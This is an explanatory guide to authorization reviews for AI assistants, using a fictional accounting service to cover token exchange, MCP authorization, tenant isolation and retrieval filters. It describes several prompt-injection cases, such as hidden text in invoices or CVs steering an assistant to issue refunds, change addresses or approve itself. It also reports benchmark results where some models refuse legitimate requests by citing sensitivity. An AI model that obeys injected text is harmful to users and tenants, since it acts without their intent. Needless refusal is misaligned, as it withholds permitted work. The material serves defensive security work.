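# Authorization Review for AI Assistants: Identity, Mandatory Filters, Approvals and Proof of Tenant Isolation

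## What does an authorization review of an AI assistant examine?

An authorization review of an AI assistant checks what people can see and do through it. Here, "assistant" means a language model and the software that gives it search, tools and memory. Companies connect assistants to their invoices, contracts, mailboxes and payment systems. A badly connected assistant can show people records they are not allowed to see, or act for them with rights they do not have. Defenders run the review before release and repeat it after each material change, such as a new tool or document source.

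An authorization review examines four things: whose identity reaches the search system and the tools, which filters apply to every request and cannot be removed by the model or the user, who approves a sensitive action before it runs, and what evidence shows that content stays with its own user and tenant. A tenant is a customer or business unit whose data must stay separate on shared infrastructure. Parts of this review are routine in software security. For instance, the University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* include one on how developers enforce access rules between a model and its data sources.

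A blue team does this work. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *blue team* as either a group that defends an organization against mock attackers or a group that gives a customer an independent technical review of its network security, often before any mock attack. The second definition fits an authorization review. The mock attackers are the red team, which emulates what a real adversary could do, according to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. A blue team has the engineers' cooperation and can read the code, so it can find a missing check that an outsider would find only by luck.

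### Authentication and authorization

Ledgerline is a fictional accounting service. Its tenants are two firms, Alder and Birch, which share its servers and search index. Ana is a clerk at Alder, and Omar is its finance manager. Ledgerline's assistant searches invoices and contracts, sends email and issues refunds. Alder lets Ana read supplier invoices but reserves some contracts for Omar, and neither may read anything that belongs to Birch.

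When Ana signs in, Ledgerline authenticates her by establishing who she is. Authorization determines what she may do, such as whether she may open a particular contract. A service can authenticate a user correctly and still give her the wrong access. This is an easy mistake to make with assistants, because there are several pieces of software between the login and the document.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale, an engineer who works on AI security, describes five layers of checking: authentication, authorization, delegation (whose authority the software is exercising), continuous context (what has changed since login) and intent (whether the user asked for this action at all). Kale places the gap at intent. For example, a user asks for a summary of a document, and hidden text in the document leads the assistant to change a customer's email address, using valid credentials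 at every step. This is one engineer's commentary, not a standard, but the distinction explains why checking identity alone is not enough.

### The path of one request

Suppose Ana types a question: how much do we still owe Marlow Paper? Marlow, a supplier, sells to both Alder and Birch.

The login service authenticates Ana and passes her identity and her tenant, Alder, to the application. If the application reads the tenant's name from a field that the browser fills in instead of from the verified login, anyone who edits that field can send a request as a Birch user. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) designed and tested an access-control architecture for assistants on shared servers. Its guarantees depend on logins being matched to the correct tenants, which they list as an assumption, so a reviewer has to check the matching.

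Next the application passes Ana's question to the assistant, and her identity can be lost at this step. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of four open-source systems from the OpenClaw family, which connect language models to chat channels and tools. None of the four gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's rights, and the study found no check that compared tool calls with those rights. One system, IronClaw, kept a stable identifier for separating tenants, but the component that communicates with the model dropped it. For OpenClaw itself this is a stated design choice, since its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. On a service like Ledgerline, the same design would leave nearly every authorization decision to the model. Ana's identity must reach the code that answers the model's calls, even if it never reaches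 the model.

The first such code is usually the retriever, the component that finds documents or passages and gives them to the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a document into six stages: the source, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and ranking, assembly of the model's context, generation, and delivery of the answer. At ingestion, before Ana logs in, the software cuts each document into passages. It must copy the tenant's name and the access control list (the record of which users and groups may read or change an item) onto every passage, or the retriever can't later check whether Ana is allowed to read it.

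At retrieval a different problem appears. Search engines rank by relevance, and relevance has nothing to do with permission. Birch's unpaid invoice from Marlow Paper may match Ana's question better than Alder's does. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for secure retrieval as the set

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where D is the shared collection, d a document, q the query, u the user, θ a relevance threshold and P the access policy. An ordinary search engine supplies the first half. Somebody has to add the second half as a mandatory filter, an authorization condition that trusted code applies to every request. If the request arrives without an identity, u is missing and P has no answer, so the retriever should fail closed, which means refuse.

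The order of the retrieval steps also matters. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) places a fixed gate between the assistant and its documents and specifies the sequence: query, candidate documents, policy decision, fetch, and finally admission to the model's context. The gate uses identifiers and labels, so it can allow or deny a document before the system fetches the text. If the system ranks sensitive content before the policy decision, the order of the results can itself leak information.

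The model then receives the question, the passages and usually the earlier turns of the conversation. Those turns can contain text that nobody has rechecked against the user's current permissions. If Alder withdraws Ana's access to a contract at noon, a passage the assistant fetched from it at ten may still be in the conversation at three.

Ana now asks the assistant to refund a duplicate payment, and the model calls a tool, a function that reads from or changes another system. Tools often run under a service identity, an account that belongs to the software and has wider rights than any one user. The payment system then receives a request that identifies Ledgerline but not Ana. The usual way to pass on her identity is a delegated token, a short-lived credential for acting on a named user's behalf. A permission check can also be out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption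 of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about software that evaluates permissions once at start-up and then relies on the stored "allow". If the loop that alternates between model and tools runs in the user's browser, a modified browser can skip the checks.

The review examines the answer last. The retriever checked what Ana may read, but a recipient is anyone who will read the output, whether or not they asked for it. If the assistant emails its summary to a mailing list, Ana's permissions don't establish whether the other readers may see it.

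### The confused deputy

The refund tool has a fault that is much older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company also gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. The billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

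Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare later granted the licence, which is also the best argument for repeating a review after each material change. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to write into that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its rights leads it to use them.

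Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. This soon became clumsy because some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user can then pass a program only files that the user could already write to. Delegated tokens apply a similar idea to assistants. The permission comes with the request instead of from the standing rights of the program acting for the user.

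At Ledgerline, the assistant is the deputy. If its service identity is allowed to issue refunds for any Alder account, and the refund tool checks only that identity, Ana can obtain any refund the assistant can issue. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. A log that records only the service identity is therefore poor evidence for a reviewer, even when every entry looks correct.

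In prompt injection, a model follows text in a message, document or web page as if it were an instruction from its user. This is a new way to exploit a confused deputy. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. Database software can keep instructions and data apart, which lets developers prevent SQL injection. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness. The article recommends limiting what a successful injection can achieve, for example by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote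 the text it is processing. Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for three years running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), although relatively few incidents have been recorded.

### Why an instruction in the prompt cannot enforce access

One shortcut is to tell the model the access rules and rely on it to enforce them. Ledgerline's developers could write in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, that the user is a clerk and that the assistant must not reveal contracts reserved for the finance manager. The retriever could then fetch everything, leaving the model to withhold the restricted contracts.

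By that point the check has already failed. The restricted contract is in the model's context, and only the model's behaviour keeps it from Ana. An odd phrasing, an injected instruction or an innocent request for a summary may bring it out. Arceo and Narsing build this into their design as an assumption: the model may leak any text it receives, so the separation has to happen before anything assembles the context. Thornton and colleagues make the same point from the other side, that an assistant cannot disclose a record it never received. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, says outright that developers must not delegate authorization to the model, through the system prompt or otherwise. (That entry belongs to the 2025 list; OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition.)

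Siu and colleagues tested how well models apply authorization rules they are given, using 135 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, the model had to carry out a request in one scenario and refuse the same request in the other. The two scenarios differed in only one fact, such as the user's rights or the verified author of a document. Ten models refused 40% of the unauthorized requests without that fact, and 86% when they had a list of the user's rights and a label on each document's source. This large improvement is a reason to give models the information, but they are still a poor access control because they let through one unauthorized request in seven.

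The average also hides two opposite failures. Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorized requests even with the full information. GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98% or more, but completed only 33% to 61% of the requests they should have carried out. In 22% of the 500 wrongly failed requests the researchers examined, the model declined because the material was sensitive and cited no permission. The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may well score higher. But where a lookup in a list of permissions gives the answer, a check in ordinary code refuses every unauthorized request, whichever model the company uses.

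Having a model write the permissions in advance works no better. Thornton and colleagues asked six models, in seven configurations, to label 105 synthetic clinical documents for their gate. The models identified a document's sensitivity level correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but in the worst case they reproduced the list of permitted readers for only 23% of documents. Across five runs of the same labelling request, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. A model can describe a contract reasonably well, but someone at Alder should decide who there may read it.

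Code outside the model also has limits. In one of the three families of scenarios in Siu and colleagues, the right answer depended on who wrote the document that prompted the action. No permission list contains that information, so the software would have to track which text led to which call. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises a related objection to checking identity only before retrieval: a document that Ana is allowed to read can contain hostile instructions, and permission rules do little to constrain the model after it has read them. The retrieval filter is still necessary, but the tools also need their own checks.

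### The usual threat model

A threat model lists the threats a system is meant to withstand and what each can do. Arceo and Narsing include a malicious tenant, a compromised client and a buggy tool. An authorization review usually adds curious users and hostile content. Curious users may intend no harm, but Thornton and colleagues find plenty to guard against even though they assume good faith throughout. For hostile content, Siu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the body of a document but cannot alter the user's request, the list of rights or the document's source label.

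| Threat | What it involves | At Ledgerline |
|---|---|---|
| Curious user | A valid login, and questions beyond the user's role | Ana asks what is in a contract that Alder keeps for Omar |
| Malicious tenant | Valid accounts at one tenant, and queries aimed at another's data | Someone at Birch searches for the prices Alder pays |
| Hostile content | Text that the assistant will read on a user's behalf | A supplier's invoice contains an instruction to email out other invoices |
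| Compromised client | A modified browser or app that skips steps or alters fields | A request from Alder names Birch as its tenant |
| Faulty tool | A bug, with no attacker needed | An invoice lookup returns a stored result from the wrong firm |

A reviewer who tests each row separately can miss the worst case, because the threats combine. A malicious tenant can also modify its own client, and hostile content does the most damage where a tool runs with broad rights.

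Arceo and Narsing exclude a compromised server process, an insider with access to the infrastructure, attempts to copy the model, and side channels, in which an attacker infers data from clues like response times. Those exclusions are reasonable for an authorization review, because filters and approvals that run on the server cannot protect against someone who controls it. The review should still list each exclusion and name who covers it. Otherwise Alder may take a passed review as assurance about Ledgerline's administrators, whom the review did not examine.

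## Whose identity reaches the retriever and the tools?

When Ledgerline's assistant calls the refund tool for Ana, the tool receives a network request with a credential attached. If the credential leaves something out, the tool has to look it up elsewhere or accept it on trust, and so does the retriever. A reviewer therefore starts by finding out which credential the tool and the retriever each receive.

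### Four designs

In the simplest design, the assistant calls every tool under one shared service identity. Some developers keep that identity and add a web request header that names the user. Others forward the token the user received at login. The remaining option is to exchange the login token for a delegated token that is specific to one tool.

| Design | What the refund tool can check | What its log shows | How it fails |
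|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service identity | That the call came from the assistant | The assistant only | Every user gets the assistant's rights |
| Service identity with a user header | That the call came from the assistant, but not that the named user is behind it | The assistant and an unproven name | Whoever controls the header chooses the user |
| Forwarded user token | That the login service issued this token to Ana, for use somewhere else | Ana only, as if she had called the tool herself | Any tool that receives the token can reuse it |
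| Delegated token | The user, the assistant, the intended service, the permitted actions and the expiry | Ana, with the assistant acting for her | The issuer grants too much, or the tool skips a check |

A shared service identity is acceptable when every user has the same rights to the data, as with published tax rates. For other data, it makes the assistant a confused deputy whenever the assistant's own code fails to check the user's rights. The credential is often a static API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who holds it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Okta and AWS, calls such keys an antipattern because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

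For the header design to be secure, Ledgerline's server must take Ana's name from the verified login, remove any copy of the header that came from outside, and be the only machine that can call the tool. In the worst version, the model supplies the user's name as an argument of the tool call, so text hidden in an invoice could make it pass Omar's name when Ana is the user. If the header is missing and the tool falls back on the service identity's own rights, Ledgerline has unintentionally returned to the shared design.

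If the assistant forwards Ana's own token, nobody can alter it unnoticed, because the login service signed it. But every token has an audience, the one service that should accept it, and the audience of Ana's login token is the assistant. A refund tool that checks the audience has to reject it. Forwarding works only if the tool skips that check or the login service issues tokens that every service accepts, and in both cases a faulty or hostile tool can present Ana's token to the other tools. The token also carries all of Ana's permissions, though the task may need only a few. If Ana later disputes a refund, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the assistant issued it.

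### Token exchange, step by step

The usual way to obtain a delegated token is RFC 8693, a standard from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It extends OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. In OAuth, an authorization server issues the tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify the request and the response and leave the trust rules to each deployment. At Ledgerline, where the login service is also the authorization server, a refund goes through these steps:

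1. Ana's message reaches the assistant's server with her login token. The server checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry.
2. The server asks the authorization server for a new token. It sends Ana's token as the subject token, which identifies the person the request is for, and its own credential as the actor token, which identifies the party that will act. It names the payment system as the audience and asks for one scope, the permission to create refunds.
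3. The authorization server authenticates the assistant, validates both tokens and checks that the assistant may act for Ana. Ana's token can settle this with a `may_act` claim that names the assistant.
4. If policy allows the request, the authorization server issues the delegated token, normally with its lifetime. It must also state the scope if it granted something other than what the assistant asked for. If it will not issue a token for that service, it returns an error.
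5. The assistant's server calls the refund tool with the new token. The tool checks the claims, then looks up whether Ana may refund this particular payment.

RFC 8693 lets a deployment skip authenticating the assistant in step 3, but warns that anyone holding a stolen token could then trade it for others. The tokens should stay in ordinary server code at every step. Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must have no access to credentials, because an injected instruction could lead it to disclose them.

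Such tokens are often JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of labelled statements called claims. Here are Ana's claims before and after an exchange at 10 a.m. Real tokens give the time in seconds.

| Claim | Ana's login token | Delegated token | What the refund tool does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | ledgerline-login | ledgerline-login | Accepts only an issuer it trusts, and verifies the signature with that issuer's key |
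| `sub` (subject) | ana-207 | ana-207 | Looks up this person's rights |
| `act` (actor) | none | ledgerline-assistant | Checks and logs which program is acting |
| `may_act` (permitted actor) | ledgerline-assistant | none | Nothing; the authorization server uses it in step 3 |
| `aud` (token audience) | ledgerline-assistant | ledgerline-payments | Rejects the token if this names another service |
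| `scope` | invoices.read contracts.read refunds.create mail.send | refunds.create | Rejects any other kind of action |
| `tenant` | alder | alder | Limits every lookup to Alder |
| `exp` (expiry) | 17:00 | 10:05 | Rejects the token after this time |

RFC 8693 defines no tenant claim, so Ledgerline has to add one. The authorization server should copy its value from Ana's verified token.

The actor claim distinguishes delegation from impersonation, and the standard permits both. A delegated token names both Ana and the assistant. With impersonation, the assistant receives a token that names only Ana, so the refund tool can't distinguish the assistant from her. A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, and even when the request includes one, the authorization server determines whether the issued token names the actor. A reviewer should therefore decode a token the server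 has issued instead of relying on the code that requests it.

A token exchange does not automatically produce a narrower or shorter-lived token. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the new token has the same scope as the original and expires 3,550 seconds (almost an hour) after it. Naming several services in one request widens the rights, because the new token grants every requested scope at every named service. Two scopes at three services make six permissions, of which the task may need only two. Ledgerline's assistant should therefore request a separate token for each tool.

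### Effective rights are an intersection

What the assistant may do for Ana at a given moment should be

R_effective = R_user ∩ R_assistant ∩ S_task

where R_user is the set of actions Ana may take, R_assistant is the set the assistant may take for anyone, and S_task is the set the current task needs. Suppose Ana may refund payments on the supplier accounts she handles and may change those suppliers' addresses. The assistant may issue refunds on any Alder account and read every Alder contract, but may not change addresses. If the task is a refund, the intersection contains refunds on Ana's own accounts and nothing else.

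The token alone can't express this result. The scope `refunds.create` does not list accounts, so the authorization server can apply the limits of the assistant and the task, but the refund tool has to check Ana's current rights to the specific payment. A tool that checks only the scope lets Ana refund payments on every Alder account. Kasselman and colleagues likewise require the receiving service to use both the agent's and the user's identifiers in its decision.

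The opposite mistake is to allow an action if either party has the right to it, as happened with the Tymshare compiler.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for connecting assistants to tools and data. An MCP client runs inside the assistant, and an MCP server provides the tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the latest version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional, so a supplier's statement that a tool "uses MCP" is not evidence that the tool checks authorization. The authorization rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that exchanges text directly with a client on the same machine takes its credentials from its environment, and the reviewer has to examine those credentials separately.

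If an MCP server implements authorization, the client must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) points out that naming the server binds the token to it only if the authorization server supports this. If the authorization server ignores the name, the token may arrive without a usable audience. The MCP server must then verify in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

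The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also bans token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token made for another service and forwards it to the next one. An MCP server for payments that needs to call a bank must obtain a separate token from the bank's authorization server. According to the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, passthrough can bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on the token's audience. The server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, and the next service's log may show the wrong source.

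Consent can fail at a proxy, an MCP server that passes requests on to another company's service. Suppose Ledgerline's proxy uses one fixed client identity at a document-storage company. Ana approves access once, and the storage company records her approval in a browser cookie. If a different program later registers with the proxy, the storage company receives the same client identity and may skip its consent screen. The new program can then gain access that Ana never approved. To prevent this, the proxy must keep its own record of which programs each user has approved and check it before contacting the storage company. Its consent page must show the program's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the result, which must exactly match the registered address.

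The July version also removed protocol-level sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a workflow number, and the client returns it as an ordinary tool argument. If the handle alone opened Ana's workflow, anyone who obtained it could continue her work, so servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. The *Security Best Practices* advise storing the state under a user ID taken from the verified token. Clients must check the issuer whenever an authorization response includes one, and must not reuse their credentials with a different authorization server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in this version and describes them all as established OAuth practice made explicit.

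One MCP rule makes it harder to limit a token's scope to the current task. When a token lacks a permission, the server should return an error that names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. A conversation that began with reading invoices may therefore end with a token that can still create refunds, long after the only refund was made. This saves the user repeated interruptions, but a reviewer should inspect a token from the end of a long session as well as one from the start.

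### Scheduled jobs and stored refresh tokens

Omar wants a list of unpaid invoices at two every morning, when nobody is logged in. The job can run under its own identity, because OAuth lets software obtain a token for itself. The log then correctly shows that no user was present, and the job needs its own narrow rights, such as reading Alder's invoices. Alternatively, the job can act for Omar with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire. Jones and colleagues do not expect a token exchange to return a refresh token normally, but they allow it for work in the user's absence and ask deployments to document when clients should expect one.

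The better identity for a job depends on whose job it is. A job that prepares a report for Omar alone should act on his behalf, so that it loses access when he does. The firm's month-end closing should have its own identity, or it will stop when Omar leaves. In both cases the reviewer should look for a named owner and an end date, since a forgotten job can run for years.

A stored refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token that expires in five minutes. MCP clients must keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. Authorization servers must also rotate them for public clients, which are programs such as browser apps that can't store a secret securely. If Ledgerline files the tokens by email address alone, a reassigned address could connect Omar's token to someone else's job.

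### Withdrawn rights

Revoking Ana's login token does not necessarily revoke the tokens made from it. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event and leaves it to each deployment to pass revocations on. Let S be the time left on Ana's login token, L the lifetime of a delegated token, and C the time for which a tool stores an "allow" decision. If no component checks Ana's current status, the assistant can make a last exchange just before the login token expires, and the tool can store a last decision just before the delegated token expires. Access can then continue for as long as

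S + L + C

after Alder withdraws it. With seven hours left on the login token, five-minute delegated tokens and decisions stored for ten minutes, this comes to seven and a quarter hours. If the authorization server checks Ana's status at every exchange, S drops out and the limit falls to fifteen minutes. If the refund tool looks up her current rights on every call and stores nothing, the delay is close to zero whatever the token lifetimes. A refresh token that survives the revocation removes the limit altogether.

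A tool can also check with the authorization server whether a token is still active, or subscribe to notices of events such as a disabled account. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, publishes the Shared Signals framework for such notices. Under the rules that Kasselman and colleagues propose, a service that receives a notice must stop using any stored tokens and decisions the notice invalidates. A reviewer should ask to see this happen, because subscribing has no effect unless the service acts on the notices.

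### Chains of agents and matching accounts

If the assistant hands the refund to a second agent that reconciles accounts, and that agent calls the payment system, the handover needs another token exchange. The final token names the reconciliation agent as the current actor and, within the same claim, lists the assistant as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, only the top-level claims and the current actor may count in an access decision, and earlier actors are informational. A refund tool that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that an agent that reads outside email started the chain.

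The authorization server has to narrow the rights at each exchange instead, so that the last token carries no more than R_user ∩ R_assistant ∩ R_reconciliation ∩ S_task. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain of actors, and they propose six ways to do it. Until such rules exist, a logged list of earlier actors is only as reliable as the server that wrote the list into the token.

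A tool may consist of many small services. Kasselman and colleagues advise against passing an access token among them, because an attacker who found it in a log file or crash dump could use it for a new transaction. They instead recommend a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount.

People also have different accounts in different systems. Ana may have a different user ID in the payment system, and Ledgerline has to match the two. Matching by email address is error-prone. A new employee may inherit a former employee's address, and an accountant who works for both Alder and Birch may use one address at both and receive a merged set of rights. Matching on the issuer, subject and tenant together is safer. If there is no match, the request should fail closed rather than continue under the service identity.

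When the other system has its own authorization server, Kasselman and colleagues recommend getting a signed grant from the home server and exchanging it for an access token at the other server. This passes Ana's identity to the other system, but someone still has to decide which account there is hers.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The parts Ledgerline needs for an ordinary refund already exist, but standards written specifically for agents are still drafts and plans.

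NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk for 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre now plans a project to demonstrate the identification, authentication and authorization of agents. NIST staff have also written blog posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Separately, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize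 token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and in September replaced it with its own version. Internet-Drafts are works in progress that expire after at most six months, and several others cover some of the same topics. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses confusion about where a token names the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the `client_id` claim, whereas McGuinness reserves that claim for the registered software and puts whoever is exercising the authority in `act`. A tool written for one convention may overlook the agent in a token written for the other. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) combines delegation across several agents with evidence of the user's consent. *OAuth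 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), an earlier proposal for agents acting on a user's behalf, expired in February 2026.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, is the OpenID Foundation's main contribution on agents so far, announced in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*). It treats lasting authority for unattended work, repeated delegation, and agents that serve several users as separate problems. The third arises at Ledgerline as soon as Ana and Omar share a conversation, because a token with one subject can't represent both.

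A reviewer can hold Ledgerline to RFC 8693 and, for its MCP tools, to the July specification. If a supplier claims to follow one of the drafts, the reviewer should ask which draft and which version, since the text may have changed or expired.

### Tests that reveal the identity in use

The running system may pass on a different identity from the one in the design documents after a fallback or a rushed fix. The reviewer therefore needs test accounts with known rights to check which identity reaches the retriever and the tools.

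In one test, two users, Ana and Omar, both ask what discount Marlow Paper gives Alder. The figure appears only in a contract that only Omar may read, so he should get it and Ana should not. The reviewer reads the retriever's output as well as the two answers. If the retriever fetched the contract for Ana, it did not apply her access rights, even if the model left the figure out of her answer. The reviewer also checks that Omar gets the figure, because a broken retriever that returns nothing to anyone would pass Ana's half of the test. The reviewer then repeats the test with Omar asking first, in case the system gives Ana a result stored for him. The equivalent test for tools has both users request a refund that only Omar may issue.

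Another test removes a user's access in the middle of a session. Ana gets access to a long test contract and asks about its first page. An administrator then removes her access, and Ana asks about the last page once a minute in the same conversation. She asks about a different page because the text of the first is already in the conversation. The reviewer compares the time until the first refusal with the limit calculated from S, L and C. A longer delay means that some token or stored decision is missing from the design documents. The reviewer should repeat the test because a single run may start just before a token expires and show an unusually short delay. Disabling Ana's account and cancelling the assistant's permission to act for her each need a separate run because different code may handle each event.

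The most informative test is often to follow one request through every log. The July version of MCP documents a convention for passing a trace identifier from one service to the next, which lets the reviewer join the entries. The identifier links the entries but does not prove who made the request. For Ana's refund, the logs might look like this:

| Log | Subject | Actor | Token audience | What the reviewer concludes |
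|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's server | ana-207 | none | ledgerline-assistant | Ana's login token arrived |
| Retriever | ana-207 | ledgerline-assistant | ledgerline-search | The exchange worked |
| Refund tool | ana-207 | ledgerline-assistant | ledgerline-payments | The exchange worked |
| Bank connection | ledgerline-payments | none | bank | Ana's identity ends here |

The last row is not necessarily a fault, since the bank may know only Ledgerline as its customer. But the refund tool is then the last place to check Ana's rights, so the bank connection must accept calls only from that tool. The same entry in the retriever's log would be a serious finding. As Kasselman and colleagues advise, the logs should contain token identifiers or hashes and never whole tokens, which could be stolen from the logs.

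The reviewer should also send each tool requests that it ought to refuse: one without a token, one with an expired token, and one with a valid token for another tool. If the refund tool accepts a token made for the retriever, it does not check the token's audience. If the design passes identity in a header instead, the reviewer should add Omar's name to a request from Ana and confirm that Ledgerline's server discards the name.

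### What a valid token cannot show about intention

All these checks leave the gap that Kale describes, because a valid token does not show what the user intended. If Ana asks for a summary of the week's invoices and hidden text in one of them prompts the assistant to issue a refund that she has the right to make, every check passes and the refund is logged under her name, even though she did not ask for it.

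The objection is correct, and the standards do not resolve it. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate a task into a list of permissions before the agent requests them, but leave the method out of scope. Identity checks still limit the harm, because the hidden text can exploit Ana's rights but not Omar's, and cannot reach anything at Birch. A narrow task scope limits the harm further. Summarizing invoices needs only `invoices.read`, so the refund tool would reject a call made with a token for that task.

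This protection can fail if the model chooses the scope after reading the invoices, because the hidden text can influence that choice as easily as it prompted the refund. Ledgerline should set the scope in ordinary code, based on the feature Ana used, before the assistant opens any document. The MCP procedure for adding scopes can still undo the protection if the authorization server grants each addition automatically, so an addition that allows payments should require Ana's approval.

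If Ana asks for a refund and the invoice leads the assistant to change the amount or payee, scope doesn't prevent the change, because `refunds.create` covers both the original and altered refunds. A transaction token can lock the amount but can't show who chose it. Ana has to confirm the details herself, and Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the assistant's own window is not sufficient authorization. The confirmation must be tied to a grant from the authorization server, which the assistant cannot produce.

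## Which retrieval filters must be mandatory, and where should they run?

A delegated token can carry Ana's identity to Ledgerline's retriever, but the retriever still has to use it to filter results. By default, search software ranks results by relevance alone.

### Relevance and permission

Vector search uses an embedding model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the question in the same way and returns the nearest passages. Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question, and hybrid search merges the two rankings. Birch's invoice from Marlow Paper shares a supplier name and much of its wording with Alder's, so either method may rank it near the top of Ana's results. In a shared index, the more alike two tenants' businesses are, the more often one tenant's documents will rank highly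 in the other's searches.

Under the secure-retrieval condition given earlier, the retriever returns document d for query q and user u only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

At Ledgerline, the access policy P has two conditions. The document's tenant must match the tenant in Ana's token, which keeps out Birch's invoices, and the document's ACL must include Ana or one of her groups, which keeps out the contracts reserved for Omar.

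Many retrievers have no relevance threshold and return the k best matches, so it matters whether the permission filter runs before or after those matches are chosen. If the retriever filters the collection first and then takes the five best passages, Ana gets the five best she is allowed to read. If it filters afterwards, she gets only the permitted passages among the overall top five, and there may be none. Both orders keep forbidden passages from her, but only filtering first reliably finds her invoice.

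### Where the filter can run

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, reports that private data can leak from the stored collection, the retrieved passages or the answer, and that each kind of leak is fixed at a different point. An authorization filter can likewise run at three points.

| Where the filter runs | What handles the forbidden text | If the filter fails | Main weakness |
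|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the search | The search engine | The application receives forbidden passages | The engine must support the filter and apply it correctly |
| After the search, before the model | The search engine and the application | The model receives them | Small tenants lose results |
| On the answer | The search engine, the application and the model | The user reads them | It misses paraphrases |

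In predicate pushdown, the application passes the authorization condition to the search engine, which applies it during the search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after the search the easiest pattern to build and the weakest, because only a single filter then keeps forbidden passages from reaching the model. It rates that pattern insufficient on its own for regulated data. Its worked example filters during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the store.

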